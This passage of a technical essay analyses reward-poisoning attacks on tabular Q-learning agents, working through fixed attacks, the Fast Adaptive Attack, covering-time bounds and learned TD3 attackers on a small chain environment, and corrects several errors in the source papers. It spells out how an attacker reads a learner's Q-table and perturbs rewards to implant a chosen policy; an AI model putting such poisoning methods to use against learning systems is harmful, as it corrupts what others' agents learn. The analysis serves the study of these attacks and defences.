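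The construction is wasteful because the attacker adds 0.105 to the reward every time the learner enters the goal, which the learner would have done anyway. The total perturbation therefore grows for as long as training lasts.

### Between the thresholds

When any change would satisfy the attacker, Δ3 is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times Δ2. This ratio is 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99, so the theorems guarantee neither the learner's safety nor the attack's success for a wide range of caps.

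Suppose an attack on the chain has succeeded for good, so that the learner always favours left at the wall and right elsewhere. If the cap is x, the reward for pushing against the wall is at most x − 0.1, and the value of pushing forever is at most ten times that, or 10x − 1. The attacker can make moving right from state 1 look as bad as possible by subtracting x from the reward for that move and for every later step on the way to the goal. This lowers the value of moving right to 0.385 − 3.439x. The learner favours pushing only if 10x − 1 exceeds this value, which requires x to be greater than about 0.103.

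This is the cap that Huang and Zhu's smallest feasible fixed attack would need on the chain. An adaptive attacker that reads the Q-table may succeed sooner, but it cannot succeed permanently with a lower cap, because the calculation already allows the perturbations to vary over time. A cap of 0.1 is slightly too low. Zhang and colleagues count attacks with that cap as feasible based on runs of 100,000 steps, but the learner can visit state 1 so rarely that a run of this length may end before the learner has corrected its mistake.

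### Covering time

The number of off-target rounds can be finite but still very large. Zhang and colleagues bound it using the covering time L, the number of steps within which the learner tries every action in every state, wherever it starts. A learner can't correct its estimate for an action it never takes, so the speed of learning depends on L.

The bound comes from Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, who studied how the speed of Q-learning depends on its step sizes. For step sizes of the form 1/t^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1, the number of steps to a table of given accuracy grows like L^(3 + 1/ω) + L^(1/(1 − ω)), leaving out the factors for accuracy and confidence. Zhang and colleagues set ω close to 1/2, which makes the larger power 5. The target set contains every table close enough to Q′, so the probability that the learner is still off target after T steps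 is at most

C exp(−√T / L^(5/2))

for some constant C. Summing over all T gives at most 2CL⁵ expected off-target rounds, which is the paper's O(L⁵) bound.

The fifth power is used for convenience, since the two exponents balance at roughly 4.3 when ω is about 0.77. Step sizes of 1/t also satisfy the paper's stated conditions, but the L⁵ bound does not cover them. Even-Dar and Mansour showed with an example that learning time can grow exponentially in 1/(1 − γ) with such step sizes.

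Later work suggests that a single power of L may be enough. In *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2020) proved a bound proportional to L, up to logarithmic factors, for a small constant step size. But their learner chooses actions by a fixed rule, while an ε-greedy learner changes its behaviour whenever the highest-valued action in its table changes. In 2025, Nanda and Chen still knew of no finite-time analysis of ε-greedy Q-learning. Their paper, *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, analyses a close variant that replaces the greedy choice with a smooth preference for higher-valued actions. The bound used in the 2020 poisoning work avoids the problem by taking L as given, so the learning time it guarantees depends on how large L is.

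### Nineteen times longer for each state

On the chain, L is large because the target policy leads away from the wall. Once the learner favours right in states 2, 3 and 4, it moves left only by exploring, on average once every 20 steps.

From state 4, the learner needs 20 steps on average to get to state 3, because each move right ends the episode and puts it back in state 4. From state 3, it usually slips back to state 4 before it gets any farther left, and then has to repeat the earlier journey. If h is the expected number of steps to go from one state to the next on its left, and h′ is the same number for the state one place to the right, then

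h = 1 + 0.95 (h′ + h), so h = 20 + 19h′

| Journey | Expected steps |
|---|---|
| State 4 to state 3 | 20 |
| State 3 to state 2 | 20 + 19 × 20 = 400 |
| State 2 to state 1 | 20 + 19 × 400 = 7,620 |
| State 4 to state 1 | 8,040 |

Adding a fifth ordinary state would add 144,800 steps. The factor of 19 is (2 − ε)/ε, so it depends heavily on how much the learner explores. At ε = 0.5 the factor is 3, and the learner reaches the wall in 72 steps. A learner that always moved at random would take 12 steps.

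Zhang and colleagues set up this recursion correctly in an appendix, but the formula they print as its solution does not solve it. For the chain it gives about 442 steps. With only two ordinary states it gives 1.2, even though the learner would need 20 on average to make the single move left. Zhang (2021), in the doctoral thesis *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking*, reprints the formula unchanged. Solving the recursion gives, for a journey of m moves to the left,

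(1 − p)(r^m − 1)/(1 − 2p)² − m/(1 − 2p), where p = ε/2 and r = (1 − p)/p

and this is 8,040 for the chain's three moves. The mistake does not affect the paper's argument, because both formulas grow about nineteenfold with each state.

### Must a fixed attack be slow?

Zhang and colleagues do not prove the claim in their abstract that non-adaptive attacks "require exponential steps". They show that the number of off-target rounds under one non-adaptive attack is at most L⁵, add that L can be exponential in the number of states, and conclude that the attack is slow. But this is only an upper bound, so the attack could be much faster. For the chain, with L = 8,040, L⁵ is about 3 × 10¹⁹, while they measured 9,430 off-target rounds for the attack with a cap of 0.2.

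A fixed attack can also succeed long before the learner has covered the environment. Suppose the attacker wants the chain's learner to move left in every state. It adds 0.2 to the reward for every move left, so that each one earns a reward of 0.1, and subtracts 1 from the reward for every move right. Entries for left can then never rise above 1, and entries for right are always negative once the learner has tried them. Because the table starts at zero, trying either action once is enough to put left ahead in that state. Each first try also moves the learner toward the next state where it has tried neither action, and left is ahead in every state within about ten moves, apart from delays due to exploration. The covering time is far longer, because a learner that favours left takes thousands of steps to get from the wall back to state 4.

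Zhang and colleagues cite the combination lock described by Jin and colleagues to show that covering times can be exponential in general. But the lock is poor evidence about fixed attacks, because it is hard for lack of early rewards, and the attacker controls the rewards. An attacker could add a small fixed bonus for each correct choice, and the learner would then get through the lock in a few episodes per choice.

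The chain with its original target is better evidence. With all entries at zero, left and right are tied at the wall, and the attack cannot succeed until the learner has reached the wall. The long wait begins once the learner favours right in the other states, which tends to happen almost at once when the cap is small. Under the false rewards computed above, the first move right from state 4 gives a reward of 1.005 and raises that entry from zero to about 0.9. After that, the learner moves left from state 4 only when it explores. An attacker with a cap of 0.2 can do little to prevent this, because the reward at the goal is still at least 0.7 after the largest possible deduction.

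A larger cap gives the attacker another option. Koenig and Simmons found that the form of the rewards greatly affects how long Q-learning takes to find a goal in an unknown environment. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, their learner starts with a table of zeros and loses 1 for every action. Actions it has tried therefore look worse than untried ones, so it explores systematically, and with n states and predictable moves it reaches a goal in on the order of n³ steps at worst. Koenig and Simmons (1996) point out in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that earlier work had judged exploration by reinforcement learning to be exponential. Penalizing each action, or changing the starting values, was enough to make it tractable.

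A reward attacker can impose such charges. Suppose its cap is 2, the cap that Zhang and colleagues use when they compare chains of different lengths. It makes ordinary moves cost 0.2 instead of 0.1, turns the reward for entering the goal from 0.9 into −1.1, and makes moving right from state 1 cost 2.1. These false rewards never change, and the target policy is optimal under them:

| State | Value of right | Value of left |
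|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.10 | −1.27 |
| 3 | −1.19 | −1.34 |
| 2 | −1.27 | −2.00 |
| 1 | −3.24 | −2.00 |

The learner's Q-values all start at zero. The first time it enters the goal, its value for moving right in state 4 drops to −0.99. Moving left still looks better, at least until the learner tries left in state 2, because an untried action worth 0 is only two moves away and each move carries a penalty of just 0.2. Exploratory moves aside, the learner reaches state 1 within about ten steps, however it breaks ties. It then needs at most two more steps to find out that moving right from there carries a very large penalty, so the 8,040-step wait for a first visit never happens.

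This attack takes more than ten steps in total, because the learner still has to learn that wandering between states 2, 3 and 4 is worse than entering the goal, and that walking back to the wall is worse still. If it settled on moving right from state 4 while its table was still wrong in state 2, it could correct the error only on a rare visit to state 2. Discounting also makes an untried action less attractive from farther away, so a longer chain would need smaller penalties. The example therefore does not prove that fixed attacks can be fast on chains of every length. It does show that the covering time under the final policy is not a lower bound on the time an attack needs, because the learner may explore before it adopts that policy.

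The remaining evidence is experimental. The time taken by the best non-adaptive attacks that Zhang and colleagues could find grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain. They searched for these attacks by training another reinforcement learner to choose the perturbations, which can miss a better attack. Rakhsha and colleagues wrote more cautiously a year later that adaptive attacks "can be exponentially faster". That seems about right for the chain with a small cap, where a fixed attack sends the learner toward the goal before it has learned anything at the wall.

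The definition of a non-adaptive attack rules out using a clock as well as reading the Q-table. An attacker with a clock could reward the learner for moving left for the first few hundred steps, then switch at a preset time to false rewards that favour the target policy. This would probably avoid most of the wait and require little knowledge, but the attacker would have to guess when to switch, whereas an attacker who can read the Q-table can switch as soon as the learner is ready.

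## 2020: the Fast Adaptive Attack on Q-learning

A fixed attack with a small cap is slow on the chain because the learner settles on moving right before it has learned anything at the wall. Zhang and colleagues presented the Fast Adaptive Attack (FAA), which avoids this by using temporary lessons, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2020. The attacker first makes moving left attractive everywhere, then teaches the learner to push against the wall once it gets there, and finally replaces the earlier lessons with the ones it wants to last. It reads the Q-table to see when the learner has learned each lesson.

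### Changing the ranking in one state

At each step, the attacker wants one or more target actions to rank above the rest in the learner's current state. These may be the actions it ultimately wants the learner to choose there, or only a way to move the learner to another state. The attacker perturbs the reward by the smallest amount that ranks the action just taken above the non-target actions if it is a target, or below the targets if it is not. Zhang and colleagues call this the greedy attack.

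The attacker starts by computing the entry that the learner would write into its table without a perturbation:

u = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Perturbing the reward by δ changes the updated Q-value from u to u + αδ. No other Q-value changes in that step, so the attacker knows exactly which values it has to beat.

If the learner has just taken a wanted action, the new entry should exceed the best unwanted entry by a small margin η, which rules out ties. Setting u + αδ equal to that level gives

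δ = (best unwanted entry + η − u) / α

If this comes out negative, the action is already far enough ahead and the attacker does nothing. If the learner has taken an unwanted action, the new entry should fall short of the best wanted entry by η:

δ = (best wanted entry − η − u) / α

Here the attacker does nothing if the result is positive.

Both formulas in the paper have +η. In the second, the plus sign would leave the unwanted action ahead by exactly η, and a learner that never explored would keep taking it forever. According to the paper's appendix, the unwanted action must end up strictly below the wanted ones, so the plus sign, which Zhang's thesis repeats, is almost certainly a misprint.

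Suppose the learner is in state 1 with entries of 0.10 for left and 0.30 for right, and the attacker wants left. The learning rate and discount factor are both 0.9, and the margin is 0.01. The learner explores by moving left into the wall, so it stays in state 1, where the best entry is 0.30:

u = 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × (−0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30) = 0.163

The entry has to reach 0.31, so the attacker adds (0.31 − 0.163)/0.9 = 0.163 to the reward. (The two values of 0.163 agree by coincidence.)

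If the learner moves right instead, and the best entry in state 2 is 0.50, the entry for right would become 0.345. The attacker has to bring it down to 0.09, which takes a perturbation of −0.283. With the misprinted sign, the perturbation would be −0.261 and the entry for right would end at 0.11, still higher than the entry for left.

With two actions, a single visit is always enough, because the attacker can either raise the wanted action or lower the other one. With more actions, it may take several visits. If the wanted action ranks last of five, a learner that never explores has to try each of the other four so that the attacker can lower them. Exploration can waste a visit on an action that the attacker has already lowered, but it can also lead the learner to try the wanted action early. Zhang and colleagues bound the expected number of visits by |A|/(1 − ε), where |A| is the number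 of actions. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, studied a helpful teacher with the same tool and no cap on rewards, and showed that |A| − 1 visits are enough for any ε. For five actions and ε = 0.1, the second bound is 4 visits and the first is 5.6.

### Why slow learners need a larger cap

The perturbation can be split into two parts:

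δ = (required entry − old entry)/α + (old entry − new estimate)

The new estimate of the action's value, based on the step itself, is r + γ max Q(s′, a′). In the example at the wall, the formula gives 0.21/α − 0.07, where only the first term depends on the learning rate α.

| Learning rate | Entry without attack | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.163 | +0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.135 | +0.35 |
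| 0.1 | 0.107 | +2.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.101 | +20.93 |

To change the entry by 0.21 in one step at a learning rate of 0.01, the attacker has to add a hundred times that amount, 21, to a reward of −0.1. Almost any check on the rewards would catch that.

A slow learner is still vulnerable, because FAA reduces any perturbation above the cap to the cap, and the attacker can then reach its target over several visits. With a cap of 1, it could lower the slow learner's entry for right from 0.30 to below 0.10 in 24 moves to the right, if the other entries stayed the same. The thresholds Δ1 and Δ2, below which the learner is safe in the long run, do not depend on the learning rate. A low learning rate delays both a capped attacker and the learner's own progress.

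### Leading the learner to a state

The attacker could apply the greedy step directly to the target policy. On the chain, it would teach the learner to move right the first time the learner visited state 4, and would probably have to wait thousands of steps for the learner to reach the wall. A learner that never explored would never get there, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the attack would fail. This attacker is slow even though it reads the Q-table at every step, so adaptivity alone does not explain FAA's speed, and the attacker must also use that adaptivity to steer the learner.

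FAA steers the learner with navigation policies. The navigation policy for a target state is the one that takes the learner there from every other state in the fewest steps on average, allowing for the learner's random exploration. On the chain, the navigation policy for state 1 is to move left everywhere.

Before training starts, the attacker computes a navigation policy for each target state and lists the target states by their distance from the starting states, farthest first. It then repeats the following procedure at every step:

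1. Go down the list to the first target state where the Q-table does not yet favour an acceptable action. This is the current target.
2. Find the wanted action for the state the learner is in. In the current target, and in target states earlier on the list, it is the action the target policy names. Everywhere else it is the navigation action for the current target.
3. Apply the greedy step, within the cap.

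Once the attacker has taught every target state, it applies the greedy step to the target policy itself for as long as training lasts.

Once the attacker has taught the target policy in a state, the learner keeps it there. The ranking of actions in a state can change only when the learner acts in that state, and the attacker then corrects the new Q-table entry in the same step. The attacker won't undo what it has taught in a target state, even if doing so would make the rest of the attack easier.

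### Why the farthest state comes first

A frozen state can block the way to other states. Suppose the attacker taught the chain's learner to move right from state 2 before teaching it anything in state 1, at the wall. The learner would have to pass through state 2 to reach state 1, but the attacker would no longer let it favour moving left in state 2. If the learner never explored, it could never get from state 2 to state 1. With ε = 0.1 it eventually would, but this would take 41 steps on average instead of 1.1.

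Teaching the nearest states first would be far slower. With states 4, 3 and 2 all frozen, the learner would need 8,040 steps on average to get from state 4 to the wall, the same wait that makes the fixed attack slow. Teaching the farthest states first reduces this to 3.3 steps once the learner tends to move left.

The reason is that a shortest route from the start passes only through states nearer to the start than its destination, and the attacker has not frozen those yet. This argument works when moves are predictable. If moves are random, a learner heading for a nearby target may land in a distant frozen state. Even with predictable moves, the route is clear only from the start, and the learner may be elsewhere when the attacker turns to the next target.

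### FAA on the chain

The table follows FAA from the first step, when all the learner's entries are zero. The margin is 0.01, and the learning rate and discount factor are both 0.9. To keep the run simple, the learner does not explore and moves right whenever its two entries are equal. The third column gives the value that the chosen action's entry would have without a perturbation in that step.

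| Step | Move | Entry without perturbation | Perturbation | Entry afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State 4, right (goal) | 0.810 | −0.911 | −0.010 |
| 2 | State 4, left | −0.090 | +0.100 | 0.000 |
| 3 | State 3, right | −0.090 | 0 | −0.090 |
| 4 | State 4, left | −0.090 | +0.100 | 0.000 |
| 5 | State 3, left | −0.090 | +0.011 | −0.080 |
| 6 | State 2, right | −0.155 | 0 | −0.155 |
| 7 | State 3, left | −0.098 | +0.020 | −0.080 |
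| 8 | State 2, left | −0.090 | 0 | −0.090 |
| 9 | State 1, right | −0.163 | 0 | −0.163 |
| 10 | State 2, left | −0.099 | −0.073 | −0.165 |

For the first nine steps, the attacker wants the learner to move left everywhere. It has to make one large change, turning the reward at the goal from 0.9 to −0.011. After that, it relies largely on the ordinary penalty for moving, which makes any action the learner has tried look worse than one it hasn't. In step 9 the learner tries moving right from state 1, at the wall, and receives the penalty. Left now has the higher Q-value there, so the learner has learned the target action for the first target state without the attacker changing that step's reward.

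The attacker now wants the learner to move right from state 2. In step 10 the learner moves left, as it has just learned to do, and the attacker punishes the move. The learner now knows to move right from state 2, but it is in state 1, where its policy is frozen on pushing against the wall. It can leave only by exploring, which takes 20 steps on average unless a time limit ends the episode first. It then needs about five more steps to learn to move right from states 3 and 4.

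The attack takes about 35 steps, and the learner spends more than half of them pushing against the wall. The total is close to the average of 30.4 off-target rounds that Zhang and colleagues measured with a cap of 1. If the learner never explored and episodes had no time limit, it would stay at the wall forever, and FAA would never teach it what to do in states 3 and 4.

After the attack succeeds, the Q-table entry for left at the wall would settle at −0.153, and the attacker would hold it there by adding about 0.085 to the reward for every further push.

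### The bound on off-target rounds

To bound the length of the attack, Zhang and colleagues measure how quickly the learner could travel if its habits suited the journey. They define the shortest ε-distance from state s to state s′ as

d_ε(s, s′) = the smallest expected number of steps from s to s′, over all policies π

for a learner that follows π but explores with probability ε. The ε-diameter, written D_ε, is the largest such distance between any two states. The usual diameter of a Markov decision process, which appears for example in *Logarithmic regret bounds for continuous-time average-reward Markov decision processes* (2022), is the same quantity without the forced exploration. It is finite only if the learner can get from every state to every other.

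The ε-diameter can be much smaller than the covering time because it assumes the learner follows the best possible policy for moving between states, which FAA can induce, while the covering time depends on the learner's current policy. Among the chain's four ordinary states, the ε-diameter is 3.3 steps, while the covering time under the target policy is about 8,040.

Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 5 covers k target states, |S| states in all, |A| actions, episodes of at most H steps, and a cap so large that FAA never reaches it. The expected number of off-target rounds is then at most

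k |S| |A| H / (1 − ε) + [ |A| / (1 − ε) ] × (|A|/ε)^k × D_ε

The first term covers the time spent teaching the navigation policies. For each target state, the attacker may have to change the learner's preferred action in all |S| states, which takes up to |A|/(1 − ε) visits per state. The term comes from counting the episodes in which the learner enters a state where it prefers the wrong action. Each of these episodes gives the attacker at least one chance to correct a preferred action and lasts at most H steps.

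The second term covers travel by a learner that already has the right habits in every state it visits. The trip to the first target state takes at most D_ε steps on average. On later trips, frozen states may send the learner the wrong way, but it eventually gets past them because it explores, taking every action with probability at least ε/|A|. According to the proof, each frozen state makes the trip at most |A|/ε times longer. On the chain, this factor is 20, the same as the average wait at the wall. The trips to all k targets add up to at most (|A|/ε)^k × D_ε, and the attacker may need |A|/(1 − ε) visits to each target.

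The claim about frozen states is not quite right. Suppose that in some frozen state, the navigation action leads to the next target with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves the learner where it is, while the frozen action sends it on a 21-step loop back to the same state. With two actions and ε = 0.1, reaching the target takes about 210 steps if the learner favours the navigation action, and 40,000 if it favours the frozen one. The ε-diameter is about 230, so the claimed limit would be only 4,600 steps. Freezing a state makes the learner succeed less often and can also make each failure take longer, but the proof accounts for only one of these effects.

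The final bound is loose enough to hold in this example, but the printed proof doesn't establish it in general. A weaker bound follows from the Markov chain tree theorem, which expresses an expected travel time as a ratio of two sums of products. Each product contains at most one transition probability from each state, so freezing one state changes each sum by a factor of at most |A|/ε and increases the expected travel time by a factor of at most (|A|/ε)². The resulting bound has twice the exponent but is otherwise similar.

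### Few target states, and grid worlds

The number of target states matters so much because it appears as an exponent. With two actions and ε = 0.1, each additional target state multiplies the second term by 20. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit k to the order of log |S|. If k is the natural logarithm of |S|, then

(|A|/ε)^k = 20^(ln |S|) = |S|^(ln 20) ≈ |S|³

For an environment with 100 states, this allows between four and five target states and gives a factor of about a million. With the corrected exponent, the factor would be about |S|⁶. Both are polynomials in |S|, which is enough for the claim of polynomial time, but an attacker could learn little from either about how long the attack is likely to take.

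Corollary 6 applies the theorem to grid worlds, in which the learner moves between neighbouring squares. If episodes last at most on the order of |S| steps, the bound becomes

O(e^k |S|² |A|)

The e^k stands loosely for exponential growth in k. The actual base is |A|/ε, which is 40 for a learner with four actions and ε = 0.1.

The corollary's |S|² comes from random walks. A learner with a well-chosen policy travels at least as fast as one that moves at random, so the time a random walk needs to get from one state to another bounds the ε-diameter from above. Zhang and colleagues state that this time is at most of order |S|² whenever the environment is an undirected graph, meaning that the learner can reverse every move. This claim is too general. In *Maximum Hitting Time for Random Walks on Graphs*, Brightwell and Winkler found that the worst graph with n points takes about 4n³/27 steps. That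 graph is a densely connected cluster with a long tail, and the walk keeps returning to the cluster. But Palacios (1990), in *Bounds on expected hitting times for a random walk on a connected graph*, gives a bound of order |S|² when no point has more than a fixed number of neighbours. A square in a grid has at most four, so the corollary's |S|² is correct for grid worlds.

When the learner cannot reverse its moves, the ε-diameter can grow exponentially. Suppose the learner has to make n correct moves in a row to reach a target state, and any wrong move sends it back to the start. FAA can teach it the correct move in every state but can't stop it from exploring. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it will still make a wrong move with probability 0.05 at each step. It then needs about 3,400 steps on average to reach the target when n = 100, and about 570,000 when n = 200.

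Zhang and colleagues use the chain to illustrate FAA, but it does not meet the condition on k, because the attacker cares about every ordinary state and k therefore grows with the length of the chain. For the original four states, the second term of the bound is about 1.2 million steps, compared with about 35 in the run above. Each extra state multiplies that term by 20, so it grows slightly faster than the covering time, which is multiplied by 19.

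FAA stays fast on the chain because of the order of the target states. Moving right in states 2, 3 and 4 takes the learner toward the remaining targets, so only the wall delays it. A longer chain would add a few steps for each state. The bound doesn't reflect this because its proof covers any order, including one in which every frozen state blocks the learner's path.

### When the learner explores very little

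The bound has the same weakness when ε is small. At ε = 0.01 the factor for each target state is 200 instead of 20, and the bound goes to infinity as ε approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues explain that this is unavoidable, because a bad order of target states can leave a learner that doesn't explore unable to reach some of them. But such a learner is easy to steer if the order is good, actions have predictable results and episodes are limited in length, because it always takes the action it values most and returns to the start when each episode ends.

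Zhang, Bharti and colleagues proved a bound that stays finite at ε = 0. Their algorithm, NavTeach, also teaches one state at a time and uses temporary navigation lessons, but it orders the states using a tree of shortest routes from the start. It works through one branch at a time, teaching the outer states before the inner ones. If two corridors lead away from the start and the teacher wants to teach every state in both, a teacher that took the farthest states first would alternate between the corridors and have to change the learner's action at the fork for almost every lesson. NavTeach finishes one corridor before it begins the other, and in any environment it has to teach each navigation action only once.

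If the teacher controls only the rewards, NavTeach takes at most on the order of

|S| |A| H × [ 1 / (p(1 − ε)) ]^D

steps. Here p is the smallest nonzero transition probability, and D is the number of moves needed to reach the state that is hardest to get to. This bound is exponential in distance instead of in the number of target states. If moves are predictable and the learner never explores, the exponential factor is 1 and the bound is simply |S||A|H. It covers only the time until the learner first has the target policy, because in that paper training stops there.

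### The cap and the knowledge FAA needs

Theorem 5 assumes that the cap never reduces the perturbations FAA would otherwise use. Zhang and colleagues call the smallest such cap Δ4. They give no formula for it, but on the chain they found by simulation that it is 1, compared with 0.132 for Δ3, the cap that guarantees a successful fixed attack. The run above suggests why Δ4 is so high. To turn the learner away from the goal on its first visit, the attacker had to cancel slightly more than the whole reward of 0.9, with a perturbation of −0.911.

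Δ1 depends only on the environment and the discount factor, while Δ2 and Δ3 also depend on the target policy. Δ4 depends on the learner's initial Q-table and learning rate as well. If the learning rate shrinks over time, there may be no finite Δ4, because later changes to the table need larger perturbations and chance can delay the learner's arrival at a target state by any amount. For example, suppose the rate at step t is 1/(1 + t)^0.77, close to the best choice in Even-Dar and Mansour's analysis. After 1,000 steps, changing an entry by 0.21 takes a perturbation of about 43. Theorem 5 therefore suits learners with a constant learning rate, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

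A smaller cap makes the problem harder, because the attacker can no longer rank an action first or last in one visit. Teaching the learner may take many visits, and it may move elsewhere in the meantime. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues also left this case open for their teacher, such as one who can only give rewards between 0 and 1.

FAA needs less knowledge of the true rewards than the fixed attack, which requires all of them in advance. FAA's greedy step uses only the reward that has just arrived, and its navigation policies and target order depend only on the transition probabilities and ε. An attacker that knew the transition probabilities but had never seen the rewards could therefore run FAA.

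The attacker needs to know a good deal about the learner, because the greedy step uses the current Q-table, the discount factor and the learning rate. An attacker who can't see the table may be able to reconstruct it, like Huang and Zhu's peer attacker, but not if the learner began training before the attacker arrived. Rakhsha and colleagues object that someone posting fake reviews usually knows little about the market's dynamics or the platform's ranking algorithm.

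FAA also relies on the learner keeping a table. Each update changes a single entry, so the attacker can change what the learner does in one state without affecting the others. In a neural network, an update for one state usually changes the estimated values of many others, so it might also change a state the attacker had already frozen. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that nobody yet knew how to extend many white-box attacks on online learners to environments that require deep neural networks.

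## 2020 and 2021: how fast adaptive attacks are, measured and at best

FAA is simple enough to prove theorems about, but it may not be the fastest attack. Zhang and colleagues looked for faster ones by treating the attack itself as a reinforcement learning problem and training a second program to solve it.

### The attack as a decision process

A program that plays the attacker needs states and actions, like any other reinforcement learner. Its state, which Zhang and colleagues call the attack state, is

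ξ = (s, a, s′, r, Q)

The attack state consists of the learner's state, action and next state, the true reward, and the learner's whole Q-table. The program's action is the perturbation δ, any number from −Δ to Δ. The learner then updates its table and picks its next action from the new table, and the environment supplies the next state and the next true reward. Together these make up the next attack state. On the chain, an attack state has 12 numbers, eight of them Q-values. On a 10×10 grid with four moves per square, the Q-table alone has about 400 entries.

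The attack state has to include the Q-table because the Q-table determines what the learner will do next. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds a similar process for attacks on a finished policy. That policy never changes, so the attacker only has to track what has happened within the current step.

The program also needs something to minimise. The obvious choice is a loss of 1 for every off-target round, but this gives it no guidance, because the loss stays at 1 until the learner has the right preference in every target state. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a loss that changes gradually:

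ρ = Σ [ best unacceptable entry − best acceptable entry + η ]₊

The sum is over the target states, and [x]₊ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. A target state therefore adds nothing to the loss once an acceptable action leads by the margin η.

This substitute can be misleading. Take η = 0.01 and compare two learners on the chain. The first has found the goal and favours right in states 2, 3 and 4, but it has never been to the wall, where its two entries are tied at zero. Its loss is 0.01. The second is six steps into the FAA run described earlier, and its loss is 0.215. The first will probably take thousands of steps to reach the wall, while FAA needs about 30 more steps to finish with the second, even though the second has a much higher loss. Steering a learner toward a distant state raises the loss before lowering it, so the program has to look well ahead for the later drop to outweigh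 the initial rise.

To solve the attacker's problem, Zhang and colleagues used Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3), a 2018 algorithm for problems in which an action can be any number in a range. One neural network chooses the perturbation, and two others estimate the loss that will follow. TD3 relies on the more pessimistic of the two estimates, and it explores by adding random noise to its own perturbations. Zhang and colleagues used it in three ways:

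- TD3 alone sees the whole attack state and has to find an adaptive attack from scratch.
- FAA with TD3 starts from FAA's perturbation δ and learns a correction δ′, so that the learner receives r + δ + δ′.
- Non-adaptive TD3 sees only the learner's state, action and next state. This was how Zhang and colleagues searched for the best fixed attacks.

Each attacker trained on simulated learners for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, or five million steps in total, and Zhang and colleagues kept the version that performed best in regular tests. The attack itself may last only a dozen steps. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) notes that helpful teachers also need a lot of training, since each episode for the teacher is a complete training run for a student. A white-box attacker can practise without using the real learner, because it knows enough to simulate both the learner and the environment.

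### Thirteen steps on the chain

All the Q-learning experiments use the victim settings already described for the chain. Zhang and colleagues ran each attack 1,000 times for 100,000 steps and averaged the number of off-target rounds.

| Attack | Cap | Off-target rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack computed in advance | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| FAA | 1 | 30.4 |
| FAA with TD3 | 1 | 13 |

The fixed attack took 9,430 rounds, not far above the 8,040 steps that a learner with the target habits takes on average to get from state 4 to the wall. Most of those rounds were presumably spent waiting for the learner to reach the wall.

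FAA looks 310 times faster than the fixed attack, but its cap is five times larger, so the ratio does not isolate the effect of adaptivity. Zhang and colleagues also tested the fixed attacks that TD3 found at caps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. These attacks got only slightly faster as the cap rose, so adaptive attacks are still much faster when both kinds have a cap of 1.

Any attack on this chain needs at least four steps, because the learner starts with a tie in each of the four target states and each step changes only one Q-table entry. The average of 13 steps is about three times that minimum.

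FAA loses most of its time waiting for the learner to leave the wall. Zhang and colleagues do not describe how the learned correction saves time, but it could do so by teaching the lasting lesson for a state just as the learner leaves that state on its way to the wall. The table below picks up the earlier FAA run after its sixth step, with the learner in state 3. As before, the learner does not explore and moves right when its entries are tied.

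| Step | Move | Entry without perturbation | Perturbation | Entry afterwards | Preference in that state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | State 3, left | −0.098 | −0.002 | −0.100 | right |
| 8 | State 2, left | −0.090 | −0.083 | −0.165 | right |
| 9 | State 1, right | −0.215 | 0 | −0.215 | left |
| 10 | State 2, right | −0.178 | +0.026 | −0.155 | right |
| 11 | State 3, right | −0.099 | +0.010 | −0.090 | right |
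| 12 | State 4, left | −0.163 | 0 | −0.163 | right |

After step 12 the learner has learned the whole target policy. FAA could not do this because it finishes the wall before it teaches anything lasting in states 2 and 3. By the time FAA gets to state 2, the learner has to move left once more to be taught, and that move takes it back to the wall.

### Where the advantage disappears

At a cap of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones, probably because the attacker can no longer steer the learner. Entering the goal still gives a reward of at least 0.8, so the learner soon comes to favour right in state 4, and the attacker can offer little reward for moving left. If the cap is x, a learner that always moves left can receive at most x − 0.1 per step, which is worth 10x − 1 in the long run. Entering the goal is worth at least 0.9 − x, so always moving left can be worth more only when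 x is above about 0.173. With a cap below that, an attacker might briefly make left look better, but it would have to wait for the learner to explore before it could build up the necessary values.

Reading the Q-table is therefore useful only to an attacker who can also change the policy the learner learns. Zhang and colleagues describe the range between caps of 0.1 and 1 as a transition that their theory doesn't cover.

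The learning rate also favours the attacker. The convergence theorems assume step sizes that shrink, but this learner's rate stays at 0.9, so every update adds nine-tenths of the perturbation to the Q-value. At a rate of 0.1, the earlier wall example would need a perturbation about twice the largest cap in these tests. The averages of 30.4 and 13 therefore come from a learner that is about as easy to manipulate as a Q-learner can be.

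### Longer chains

Zhang and colleagues measured how the cost grows on chains of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states, counting the goal, with a cap of 2. The costs of the best fixed attacks formed a roughly straight line on a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis, which indicates exponential growth. The costs of FAA and of FAA with TD3 grew in proportion to chain length.

The exponential growth must be much slower than the theory of covering times would suggest. A run lasts 100,000 steps, so no average can exceed that number, and the shortest chain needs at least two steps. Exponential growth between those limits is at most a factor of 3.3 per added state. The time that a learner with the target habits needs to get back to the wall grows by a factor of 19 per added state, and would be about seven trillion steps on the 12-state chain. So the fixed attacks that TD3 found did not rely only on the learner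 wandering back. With a cap of 2, an attack could also, for example, penalize every move enough that the learner explores before it settles down.

I would not put much weight on the shape of that line in any case. Four of the five lengths lie between 3 and 6, and the program that searched for fixed attacks trained in episodes of 1,000 steps, so an attack that needed several thousand steps would almost never have succeeded during training.

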